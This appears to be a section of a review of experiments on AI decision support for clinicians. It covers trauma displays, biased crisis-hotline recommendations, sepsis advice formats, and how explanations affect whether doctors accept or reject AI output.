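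The experiment also did not show that the synthesis is useless. The interval for its effect compared with no support runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about 16. This interval is the widest relative to its estimate, partly because each participant saw only three cases with the synthesis.

The raw odds ratio for the synthesis is 1.02, which is practically no benefit, but the adjusted ratio is 1.26. Adjustment of this kind tends to move any odds ratio a little further from 1, but the effect on a ratio of 1.02 would be very small. Differences between participants can't explain the change either, because everyone worked under all three conditions. The most likely explanation is that the cases people happened to see without AI support were somewhat easier.

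Difficulty affected accuracy far more than the display did. The odds of a correct answer were 5.76 times as high for clear decisions as for borderline ones. This implies that, across all three conditions, participants got roughly 83% of clear decisions right and slightly under half of borderline ones, which is about chance. Advice that is right 60% of the time can improve on that. For borderline decisions alone, the odds ratio for information plus recommendation against no support rose to 2.23 (1.29 to 3.87), while the other comparisons were still not significant.

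Individual participants did not differ measurably in accuracy after the statistical model adjusted for the case and the other factors. Trainees did not differ significantly from senior doctors. Critical care physicians did better than emergency physicians, with an odds ratio of 2.22, but only four critical care physicians remained after the exclusion.

### Most answers came before the advice

Participants often answered before hearing the whole case. In 44 of 408 instances, they had answered the transfusion question by the time they heard how the child was injured. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance report and the first emergency department vital signs but before the physical examination findings. Participants later changed 89 of their answers (11%), more often on neurosurgery than on transfusion. They ran out of time in only eight instances.

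In 134 of the 408 decisions in the "information plus recommendation" condition, participants answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. This limits what the experiment can reveal about recommendations, because a third of the decisions counted under that condition were made without seeing one.

Participants got about 70% of those decisions right, compared with 61% (168 of 274) where the advice did appear. This difference doesn't show that the advice did harm, since people finish quickly when a case is easy. But decisions that no recommendation could have influenced raised the average from 61% to 64.4%.

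The researchers found no significant difference between the conditions in the time to a first or final answer, measured as a share of the time allowed. The recommendation arrived after most people had answered, so there was little room for a difference. The result suggests that a recommendation doesn't slow doctors down when it arrives this late and they don't have to stop and respond to it, but it is weak evidence about designs that interrupt them earlier.

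### When the recommendation did appear

For the 274 decisions in which participants saw a recommendation, Mastrianni and colleagues report what happened next.

| What the participant did | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| First answered after the advice, and was right | 29 | 6 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
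| Switched from right to wrong | 15 | 2 |
| First answered after the advice, and was wrong | Not given | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total stated | 203 | 71 |

The preprint reports 69 wrong answers after correct advice but accounts for only 66 of them: 51 that participants kept and 15 that they switched to. The other three could be late first answers, a category the preprint reports only for wrong advice. Or the text may have merged two categories, in which case three participants switched to a wrong answer and 15 gave a late, wrong first answer.

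The second version is easier to believe. As printed, the numbers would mean that participants switched from the right answer to the wrong one 15 times after seeing advice that agreed with them, as often as they corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

Two useful figures don't depend on the missing three. Correct advice contradicted a wrong answer 66 times, and participants corrected themselves in 15 of those cases (23%). Wrong advice contradicted a right answer 31 times, and participants switched to the wrong answer twice (6%). These are rough values for *u* and *v* in the accuracy formula from the previous section, fairly close to the 0.3 and 0.1 of the starting case. These clinicians were much harder to mislead than the pilots in the icing simulator. But the 6% is based on only two decisions, and some participants might have changed their minds without any advice.

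Over-reliance was therefore a minor problem here. Participants gave 34 wrong answers after wrong advice, but they had chosen 26 of those before they saw it. Under-reliance was a bigger problem, because someone who always followed the recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, while participants who saw the advice were right 61% of the time. Participants had no way of knowing this because they hadn't been told how accurate the system was.

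Mastrianni and colleagues offer several reasons for the reluctance. The advice came after most participants had made up their minds, and experts may rely on a system less than novices do. Many participants also said they feared relying on it too much. The paper also cites earlier work in which clinicians rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI.

### How much of the gain came from the recommendation?

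In the condition that included a recommendation, participants got about 263 of 408 decisions right, about 35 more than the 228 expected at the unaided rate of 55.8%. The counts above let us estimate how many of those 35 the recommendation could have produced directly.

In about 77 decisions, participants changed their answer or gave their first one after the advice appeared, and they got 51 of these right. If they had instead kept any earlier answers and got 55.8% of the others right, they would have been correct in 36 to 42 of the 77, depending on where the missing three belong. On this estimate, the recommendation added 9 to 15 correct answers, so at least 20 of the 35 extra correct answers were settled before participants saw any advice.

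The same puzzle shows up in the researchers' own breakdown by time:

| Condition | Final answer during the report | Final answer after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Information synthesis | 55% correct | 65% correct |
| Information plus recommendation | 64% correct | 68% correct |

The two AI displays showed the same information during the report, but the answers participants settled on in that period were 64% correct in one condition and 55% correct in the other. After the report, when only one group had a recommendation, the gap was three percentage points.

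Some of the nine-point gap comes from how the answers are sorted. When a participant answered wrong during the report and corrected the answer on seeing the advice, the answer is counted in the right column instead of the left, which raises the left column's accuracy. But there were few such switches, and counting them all in the left column as wrong answers lowers accuracy during the report only to 62% or 63%.

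Participants may also have saved hard cases for the end once they had learned to expect a recommendation, leaving the easier ones in the left column. Answer times did not differ significantly, which counts against this. Expecting a recommendation might even have made participants more careful, though none of their comments in the article suggest it.

A difference in case difficulty is another possible explanation, since the unaided cases seem to have been easier. But adjusting for the cases hardly changes the odds ratio between the two AI conditions, from 1.40 to 1.44. This makes an imbalance in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the adjustment covers all answers, not just the early ones.

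Chance alone may explain the nine-point gap. If the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large between groups of roughly this size about one time in 20. The true probability is likely higher, because there were only 12 cases and answers to the same case tend to be alike.

The researchers' follow-up analysis is consistent with this. In the condition that added a recommendation to the synthesized information, they found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct. If the content of the recommendation had produced most of the benefit, accuracy should have dropped noticeably when it was wrong. Among decisions where participants saw the recommendation, accuracy was 65% when it was correct and 51% when it was wrong, but the wrong recommendations always came with borderline decisions, which people got wrong more often anyway.

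Mastrianni and colleagues suggest a more favorable view of the recommendations, that they worked as cognitive forcing by making people reconsider an answer they had reached early on little information. A prompt to think again could help even when the advice is wrong, and the pattern of 15 corrections against two mistaken reversals fits this explanation. But it can't explain differences in answers that were final before the prompt appeared. Researchers could separate those differences from the recommendation's effect by showing everyone the same display and deciding at random, once the report ends, whether to add the recommendation. Any difference between the groups before that point would be due to chance, and researchers could measure how answers changed afterward.

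### Eighteen considered the advice and twelve ignored it

After the last case, participants ranked the three types of support. They rated both AI displays as more effective than no support. In overall preference, only information plus recommendation ranked significantly above no support, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two displays on any ranking. Participants rated the synthesized information highly even though it produced almost no measured gain in accuracy. They said that it helped them keep track of findings they had only heard and showed them at once which vital signs were abnormal, so it may have made their work easier.

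Participants were split on the recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, often to check a decision they had already made. An emergency physician with 39 years of experience found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon with 22 years of experience found conflicting recommendations "discomfiting" and said they led to second-guessing. Another emergency physician had changed some answers but wasn't sure the changes were right.

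Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. Some thought the recommendations lacked nuance, and others didn't trust a system whose training they knew nothing about. The surgeon who disliked second-guessing wrote that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data" and asked whose recommendations the AI was using. This is close to Zeiser's objection to hidden values.

The demand for information about training contrasts with the survey, in which only three of 19 physicians wanted to know how the developers had built the model. The two groups may differ, since most of the survey's respondents were emergency physicians and most of the experiment's participants were surgeons. Or people may not miss such information until a system's advice contradicts their judgment. The researchers withheld this information to avoid biasing participants, and some of the twelve might have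 used the advice if they had seen the system's track record. Averaging accuracy across people who use advice and people who ignore it will understate its effect on those who use it, and the article doesn't report accuracy separately for these two groups.

Seniority could matter more in a hospital than it did online. A surgical resident with two years of experience said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, because they would assume its training reflected the best standard. Another resident thought disagreeing would be hard but possible, because doctors already set aside test results that don't fit the patient. Participants also worried that overriding the system could cause distrust within the team or have legal consequences.

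Participants in the experiment worked alone at a computer, so their answers couldn't reflect the teamwork of a trauma bay, where two leaders from different specialties have to agree on a plan. A display that everyone can see might help them agree, as the physicians in the design interviews hoped. It could also give them something new to argue about if one leader follows the recommendations and the other ignores them on principle. In *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni and Kmetz-Cutrone (2025) compare AI decision support with the introduction of clinical practice guidelines and suggest that, over time, it may influence how clinicians train and how they learn to look at patients. The resident with two years of experience similarly described "learning from the AI" in the experiment.

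### Early advice or accurate advice

In radiology, software can analyze an image before the doctor opens it, but in trauma care it receives information about the child at the same time as the team, or possibly later. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that designers must trade accuracy against timing. Early advice is based on less information, but it can stop a team from preparing blood for a child who doesn't need it. They add that where slow decisions are dangerous, advice may have to come before the doctor has formed a view.

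By the accuracy formula, advice that is 75% accurate would add about 6.7 percentage points where people see it. This assumes unaided accuracy of 56% and uses the experiment's rates of 23% for accepting a correction and 6% for giving up a right answer. People saw the advice in only two-thirds of decisions, so the overall gain would be about 4.5 points.

Now suppose the system gives its advice early, when it is only 65% accurate, and everyone sees it. If people accept 40% of corrections and give up 20% of their right answers, the gain is 7.5 points, so the early advice does more good than the late advice despite being less accurate. If they give up right answers as readily as wrong ones, at 40%, the gain shrinks to 3.6 points and the late advice is better. The early figures are invented, but they show that a designer would need to find out both how much accuracy the model loses by giving advice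 early and whether doctors can still recognize bad advice before they have examined the child.

Mastrianni and colleagues also propose a kind of support that doesn't tell clinicians what to do. A system could estimate how likely a missing piece of information is to change its recommendation, how long that information would take to get, and how the patient might change in the meantime. One physician described weighing these factors when deciding whether to wait for a CT scan (a detailed X-ray of the head) before neurosurgery. For the girl on the bicycle, the display might show that an ultrasound would take three minutes and has a good chance of reversing the advice to transfuse. The doctor would still have to decide whether she could safely wait. The researchers have not tested this idea. It resembles information synthesis, though the system needs a recommendation in the background to calculate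 what might change.

All of these displays depend on data that a person enters or a machine captures. If a nurse gets to the checklist two minutes late, the synthesis is two minutes out of date and the recommendation comes even later. The online experiment could not measure the effect of such delays, because each finding appeared on the screen as the voice reported it. Mastrianni's (2024) dissertation, *Designing computerized support for identifying and treating patients with life-threatening injuries*, describes new features for a digital checklist to record the details that identify high-risk patients, and alerts that prompt staff to document critical findings on time. All six hospital systems ran trauma centers of the highest level, and smaller hospitals may have fewer people to keep the record current.

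### Who checks the synthesis?

Participants said much more about bias and over-reliance when asked about recommendations than when discussing the synthesis, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that clinicians who regard the display as neutral may not look for its errors. A few participants did recognize that the synthesis could mislead, including one who worried that it might put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information" or draw attention away from findings that nobody had reported.

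The authors suggest showing which findings are still missing. This would help with omissions, but it would take up space on a display that physicians wanted to be clean and concise.

The warning is plausible, but it is based on participants' written answers to a few questions at the end of the experiment. The researchers planted errors only in the recommendations, so they did not test how clinicians respond to errors in the synthesized information. In an equivalent test, some participants would see a table with a mistyped blood pressure or a missing head injury while the voice reported the correct finding, and the researchers would count how many noticed.

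## Clinician experiments that vary how directive the advice is

The trauma displays either recommended an action or gave no advice. Designers can also choose something in between, such as a warning flag, a list of reasonable options or a list of treatments to avoid. The argument for less directive advice is that every model makes mistakes, and clinicians may notice them more easily when they haven't been told exactly what to do. Two large experiments tested this on clinicians and had conflicting results.

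There is little other evidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 participants. By the review's count, wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined its effect. Only two of the 45 studies varied the style of the advice, and only one of those, by Adam and colleagues, compared an instruction with a neutral description.

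### Police or an ambulance

Adam and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to send the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

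About a quarter of the clinicians had no AI support. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike. Some participants read a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence where the model would have recommended the police, and no flag where it would have recommended medical help.

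The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% intervals.

| AI support | African-American vs. Caucasian | Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | AI suggested police vs. did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
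| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians without AI support showed no detectable bias, though the researchers acknowledge that stating a man's race outright may not trigger the prejudices that a name or an accent would. Biased recommendations made clinicians more likely to send the police to African-American and Muslim men. The odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54, so if clinicians had sent the police to 30% of Caucasian men, they would have sent them to about 40% of African-American men. Biased flags had no significant effect of this kind. The results were similar for people without clinical training, so clinical experience did not visibly reduce the effect of biased recommendations.

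As with the trauma displays, the two formats need a direct comparison. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives *p* ≈ 0.03 for religion and *p* ≈ 0.25 for race for the difference between biased recommendations and biased flags. The last column gives firmer evidence that clinicians followed biased recommendations far more than biased flags (*p* < 0.001).

The design also made the flags weaker for a reason unrelated to their wording. With recommendations, every call came with a message, so the odds ratio of 2.74 combines the effect of recommending the police on some calls with the effect of recommending medical help on the rest. With flags, the second group of calls came with no message. If the two recommendations have equally strong effects, one alone would produce an odds ratio of about 1.66, the square root of 2.74. The unbiased flag's odds ratio was 1.57, so neutral wording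 may have made little difference when the model was unbiased.

This can't explain why clinicians ignored the biased flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model proposed calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have thought this unreasonable. If so, the flags protected people because the model made errors often enough for clinicians to notice within eight calls. Clinicians would have less warning if the errors were rarer.

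Descriptive output can also impair clinicians' judgment. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one experiment, the treatment had no effect.

### A sepsis model that did worse on complex cases

The second large experiment, by Sivaraman and colleagues, used advice that was weak rather than deliberately biased. It concerned how much intravenous fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give them vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while too much fluid can collect in the lungs.

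The model finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. It groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours and calculates the share of each group who died in the hospital. Then it recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors.

The researchers checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the model would have recommended. The scoring gave 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ function.

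| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's score minus clinicians' score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Severe organ failure | 26% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| Widely differing plausible treatments | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Many plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Abnormal values in many organ systems | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |

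None of the negative scores differs significantly from zero. But the model's advantage was significantly smaller for patients with widely differing treatments, and for those with many abnormal values, than for other patients. Severe illness alone made no such difference, which suggests that complexity, rather than severity, reduced the model's advantage.

The overall gain of 2.97 is about a tenth of the difference between the values for death and survival. That is surprisingly large, given that the model agreed with the doctors on vasopressors 90.5% of the time and on fluids 67.6% of the time. Doctors tend to withdraw drugs from patients who are recovering, so patients taken off drugs will die less often even if stopping the drugs has no effect. The model compares patients with similar recorded severity, but it lacks anything a doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't record. One of the sample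 screens advises the physician to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors, which is advice this problem could produce.

### One recommendation, several options or several warnings

The researchers then chose six complex cases and recruited critical care physicians, 228 of whom completed the study. Each physician decided four to six cases, one of them without AI. In the other cases, one group saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated death rate, another saw the two or three best treatments as options to consider, and the last saw the one to three worst as options to avoid.

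Five sepsis specialists, who had not seen the AI's output, had rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, of which one to four were optimal.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians always followed the advice | Adjusted odds ratio vs. no AI (95% interval) |
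|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10–2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72–1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54–1.22) |

No form of advice produced significantly better decisions than no AI. The interval for the single recommendation excludes 1, but the *p*-value was 0.077 after the researchers corrected for the added risk of a false positive from making six pairwise comparisons among the four conditions. The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (1.39 to 3.12) in favor of the single recommendation.

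The result depends somewhat on the scoring method. The researchers had planned to use the full seven-point ratings but switched to optimal choices because they are easier to interpret. On the planned measure, the odds ratio for the single recommendation against no AI was only 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67), and its advantage over the options to avoid was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The single recommendation beat no AI in a supplementary analysis that also counted "good enough" treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice (odds ratio 2.26, 1.36 to 3.74). The planned analysis deserves more weight because it measures how well physicians did with this system, while the adjusted one estimates how well the format might work if the quality of the advice were equal.

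The results on all of these measures weigh against softer advice. When the AI listed poor options to consider, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% without AI to 17.8%. Listing these treatments made them look respectable. When the options to avoid included a good treatment, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Sound warnings changed almost nothing, because few physicians would have chosen the bad treatments without them.

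### How physicians improved on poor recommendations

Physicians who saw the single recommendation made optimal choices 56.3% of the time, although the recommendation was optimal only 31.8% of the time. The recommendation did influence their choices, since the share who chose exactly the recommended plan rose from 8.0% without AI to 26.8% with it. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

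To see what else had changed, Sivaraman and colleagues laid the treatments out on a grid and counted how many physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one. Suppose the system recommends up to a liter of fluid and one vasopressor. On a simplified grid, the neighboring plans are these:

| | Diuretic (removes fluid) | No fluid | Up to 1 L | More than 1 L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Other | Other | Neighbor | Other |
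| One vasopressor | Other | Neighbor | Recommended | Neighbor |
| Several vasopressors | Other | Other | Neighbor | Other |

A neighboring plan keeps one half of the recommendation and changes the other half by one step. When the advice was good, the share of physicians who chose a neighboring plan fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it. When the advice was poor, that share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise alone was not significant (*p* = 0.09), but the change with AI differed significantly between good and poor advice. With poor advice, neighboring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans farther away (odds ratio 48.4, 13.6 to 172.6).

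The researchers call this advice adaptation. In their account, a physician forms an impression of the patient, sees a recommendation that conflicts with it, and reconsiders. The physician then moves toward the recommendation without accepting all of it.

One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection whose blood pressure was 71/53 after a liter of fluid. Faint crackling sounds in her lungs were a reason for caution about giving more. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those without AI to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. None of the model's 12 plans was conditional, so the physicians can't have copied the idea from the screen.

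Some comments also support this account. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case or re-evaluate it, and five of the seven were in the single-recommendation group. One felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require physicians to recognize bad advice, fits the grid equally well. If every physician moves one square toward the recommendation, whether it is good or bad, those who would have chosen a neighboring plan choose the recommended one, and those who were two squares away become neighbors. The share of neighbors then falls when many physicians start out next to the recommendation, as they did when it was good, and rises when most start farther away.

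Moving partway helped in these cases because the best treatments were usually next to the poor recommendations. If the best treatment had been in the opposite corner of the grid, the same habit would have taken physicians away from it. The self-reports are inconclusive. Physicians in the single-recommendation group were more likely to say that the AI made them second-guess their plan, which suggests reconsideration, but also more likely to say that it gave them their initial plan, which sounds more like anchoring.

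The researchers added the grid analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result. A new experiment could test that explanation by including some recommendations that are wrong by one square and others that are wrong by three. Physicians who truly reconsider should do reasonably well with both.

Either way, the study shows a limit of the yes-or-no accuracy formula used earlier, which cannot account for a physician who gets something useful out of a wrong answer. With the trauma experiment's rates of 23% for accepting a correction and 6% for giving up a right answer, the formula predicts that advice that is right 31.8% of the time will raise accuracy from 47.1% by only about two points. The observed rise was nine points, though that figure is uncertain.

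### Lists of options in primary care

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found that lists can influence doctors, although the sepsis result might suggest otherwise. They gave 402 US physicians two written cases and varied the number of alternatives to the existing plan. In one case, a patient with back pain had asked for more of an opioid, and an alert suggested either one anti-inflammatory drug or several. In the other, the physician was about to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon and could also start a new anti-inflammatory drug.

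Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one and in 62.1% when they saw two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 1.09 to 3.30). The effect was larger for the opioid, where the share rose from 30.5% to 56.4%.

This contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan. When there were two alternatives, 28% of physicians chose one of them, compared with 47% when there was only one. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that people are more likely to keep the status quo when the choice is harder. Collins, who co-authored the new trial, counts 622 citations of their paper in *More options, more action*.

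Random choice could explain part of the new result. A physician who picked at random would choose an alternative half the time with one on the list and two-thirds of the time with two, a rise about as large as the observed one. But with four alternatives, random choice would raise the figure to 80%, while the observed figure in the opioid case stayed at 55.2%, the same as with two. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may group similar drugs together and take the size of the group as a hint about what to do.

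The two groups of physicians also differed in their share of women, which was 58% among those who saw one alternative and 41% among the others. Random assignment would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000. After randomization, the survey company removed 49 responses because the physicians answered too quickly or failed attention checks, and the researchers couldn't compare the people removed with those who remained. These problems don't overturn the result, but they make the exact size of the effect less certain.

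The primary care trial involved no AI model, and every alternative it listed was medically appropriate. It therefore measured whether lists get physicians to switch, and it can't show whether lists protect them from bad advice. Lists also influenced physicians in the sepsis experiment, where showing options to consider raised the share who chose a listed treatment from 15.6% to 38.5%. Many of the options in the sepsis cases were not reasonable choices.

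### Why softer advice helped in one experiment and not the other

Much of the disagreement between the hotline and sepsis experiments comes from what they measured. The hotline calls had no correct answers to score against. Adam and colleagues measured whether a man's race or religion affected the decision, and by that standard the clinicians without AI had already done as well as possible. A biased model could only make things worse, so the best display was the one with the least influence, and a blank screen would have done as well as the flags. In the sepsis experiment, physicians could score higher by using the advice, so a display they ignored would not have raised their scores.

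The hotline participants also had no intermediate option. A participant who half believed the recommendation still had to send either the police or an ambulance, while a sepsis physician with the same doubts could accept the fluid plan and change the drugs. Many medical decisions are matters of degree. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, for example, measured the influence of AI advice by how far it shifted the dose doctors prescribed. Even the decision about the girl on the bicycle has intermediate steps, since a doctor who doubts the advice to transfuse can have blood brought to the room and repeat the ultrasound before giving any. The trauma experiment recorded only yes or no, so it could not have detected that response.

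Biased advice is also harder to catch than poor advice. Each biased recommendation can look sensible for the man in question, and the pattern appears only across many calls. A poor sepsis recommendation, by contrast, conflicts with facts about the patient that the physician has just read. The physicians were also equipped to notice the conflict, since 78% of them rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Choosing between the police and an ambulance is not strictly a medical decision, and the clinicians who made it had no comparable expertise.

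The less directive format was shorter in the hotline experiment but longer in the sepsis experiment. A flag is quick to read, but comparing three treatment plans takes effort, especially if they conflict. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Eight physicians complained that the AI added to their burden, and none of them were in the single-recommendation group. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that simplicity may matter more than how directive the advice is. The study's usability ratings provide only limited support for this, because they did not differ significantly between the three formats.

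Experience may determine which clinicians can use competing options. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested a design that presents contrasting explanations and leaves the clinician to judge between them. Experienced users became more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), but less experienced users benefited less, possibly because of the mental effort required. The sepsis physicians were also experienced, and options without arguments did not help them. Perhaps experts need the arguments more than the options, though a *p*-value of 0.045 is weak evidence for this.

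An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same physicians both directive and neutral advice, each in short and long versions, on cases with known answers, and by making some errors in the advice systematic and others random. Until someone runs it, the hotline result is a reason to be careful with blunt recommendations when a model may be biased and the choice has only two options, but it does not justify expecting softer wording to protect clinicians in general.

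### A flag or a list is not an information synthesis

None of these experiments tested information synthesis. All the hotline participants read the same call summaries, and all the sepsis physicians read the same case descriptions. The AI added only a conclusion, which the researchers worded as an instruction, a flag, a set of options or a set of warnings. In contrast, the synthesis display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested organized the data and offered no conclusion. The hotline and sepsis results are therefore evidence on how to word advice, but only indirect evidence on whether to give it.

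Some of the sepsis physicians wanted synthesized information without a recommendation. Eight asked for a descriptive summary of the patient, and five of those eight had been shown treatments to avoid. Three others, all of whom had also been shown treatments to avoid, wanted the AI only to bring up evidence.

One of the six cases shows what such a display might add. A 71-year-old man with heart failure and an infected gallbladder had received three liters of fluid in 24 hours. Over roughly the same period, his blood pressure fell from 115/61 to 100/52, and the staff raised a pressure setting on his ventilator from 10 to 15 because his oxygen level kept dropping. These facts were scattered through a page of text and laboratory values. A synthesis would put them side by side, so a physician could quickly see that he had needed more breathing support while receiving the fluid. The physician would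 still have to decide whether to stop the fluid.

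## Clinician experiments on showing the factors behind an output

In the hotline and sepsis experiments, the AI gave its conclusion without reasons. Many systems add reasons, and the usual argument for this is that clinicians who see the factors behind an output can tell good output from bad. In the accuracy formula, a useful explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept a correction (a higher *u*) and less willing to give up a right answer (a lower *v*). An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing raises both *u* and *v*.

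To test the argument, researchers have to count how often clinicians reject wrong output. Many have instead measured outcomes such as how much clinicians say they trust the system or how often they agree with it. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only 13 analyzed right and wrong advice separately.

### Five ways to show the factors

The simplest explanation lists the input values, as the trauma displays did. Here is how that form and four others might look for the girl on the bicycle, with invented numbers:

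| Form | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Listed input values | Heart rate 128, abdomen tender, slightly drowsy |
| Feature weights | Average risk 4%; tender abdomen +17 points, heart rate +12, drowsiness +3 |
| Highlighted image region | A colored patch beside the spleen on an ultrasound image |
| Similar past cases | Seven of the 20 most similar children needed blood |
| Counterfactual | At a heart rate of 110, her risk would be 24% |

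A finding's feature weight reflects how much the model's output changes between a baseline value and the patient's own. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used the median values of 100 past patients as the baseline for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Similarly, a heatmap colors the areas of an image that influenced the output most.

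Brown and colleagues produced counterfactuals with software that looks for the smallest set of a patient's findings that would bring the risk below a cutoff if replaced with other patients' values. One patient would not have been in the top 5% of risk if their heart rate and breathing had been slower, their blood pressure higher and their supplementary oxygen lower. The researchers also tested rules, which list findings that keep a patient in the high-risk group almost regardless of the other findings.

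Feature weights, heatmaps and counterfactuals describe the model, but a doctor can easily mistake them for statements about the patient's body. For example, a drug that slowed the girl's heart rate to 110 would lower the displayed risk to 24%, but it could be dangerous if she is bleeding.

### Two wrong recommendations

Suppose the screen recommends a transfusion for the girl, who is not bleeding, because a nurse swapped two digits of her blood pressure. The first factor on the list is "systolic pressure 69". The doctor sees 96 on the monitor and sets the recommendation aside. Without the list, the doctor would have had no hint of the mistake.

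In another version, every entry is correct. The screen lists a heart rate of 128, a tender abdomen and drowsiness, all of which a doctor would expect with a bleeding spleen. But her heart is racing because she is frightened, her abdomen is tender because the handlebar bruised the muscles, and she is drowsy because the ambulance crew gave her a painkiller. The model has no data on her fear or the painkiller, so the list can't include either. Here the list makes a wrong recommendation look better founded than it would have alone.

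Listing the factors behind an output can reveal a data error or a model's reliance on something irrelevant, but it is much less useful when the output is based on sensible findings and the model lacks a crucial fact.

### Intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician

Two studies from 2023 used the AI Clinician, a well-known model for treating sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and laboratory values. For each group, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses is predicted to prevent the most deaths.

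Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients each. They had no AI for one patient and only a written recommendation for another. For a third, they also saw a chart of the five findings that most influenced the recommendation, and for the fourth, a chart comparing five treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

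Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when the chart of findings was added to the recommendation than when they saw the recommendation alone, and they said the chart version increased their confidence more. But they chose exactly what the AI recommended about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% for clinicians who hadn't seen the recommendation, a difference of about two decisions in 24. The study was too small to detect a modest effect on agreement, and the higher ratings may partly reflect familiarity, because everyone saw the versions in the same order.

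In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and three either accepted each recommendation whole or dismissed it. Two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluid but postponing the vasopressor, much as physicians later did in the larger sepsis experiment. The recommendation had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI.

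Negotiators made the most use of the charts, with mixed results. One gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few doctors had done so for similar patients. Another rejected the AI's advice because low blood urea seemed a poor reason to prefer fluids to vasopressors. This objection exposed a gap in the chart, which explained why the model had put the patient in a particular group but not why it recommended that treatment for the group.

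The charts also took effort to interpret. Clinicians rated cases as significantly harder when they saw the comparison of treatments than when they had no AI. One said that an unexpected factor made you "try and guess where the recommendations are coming from".

The second study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured doses instead of yes-or-no agreement. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each. The doctors had no help for some patients. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with feature weights.

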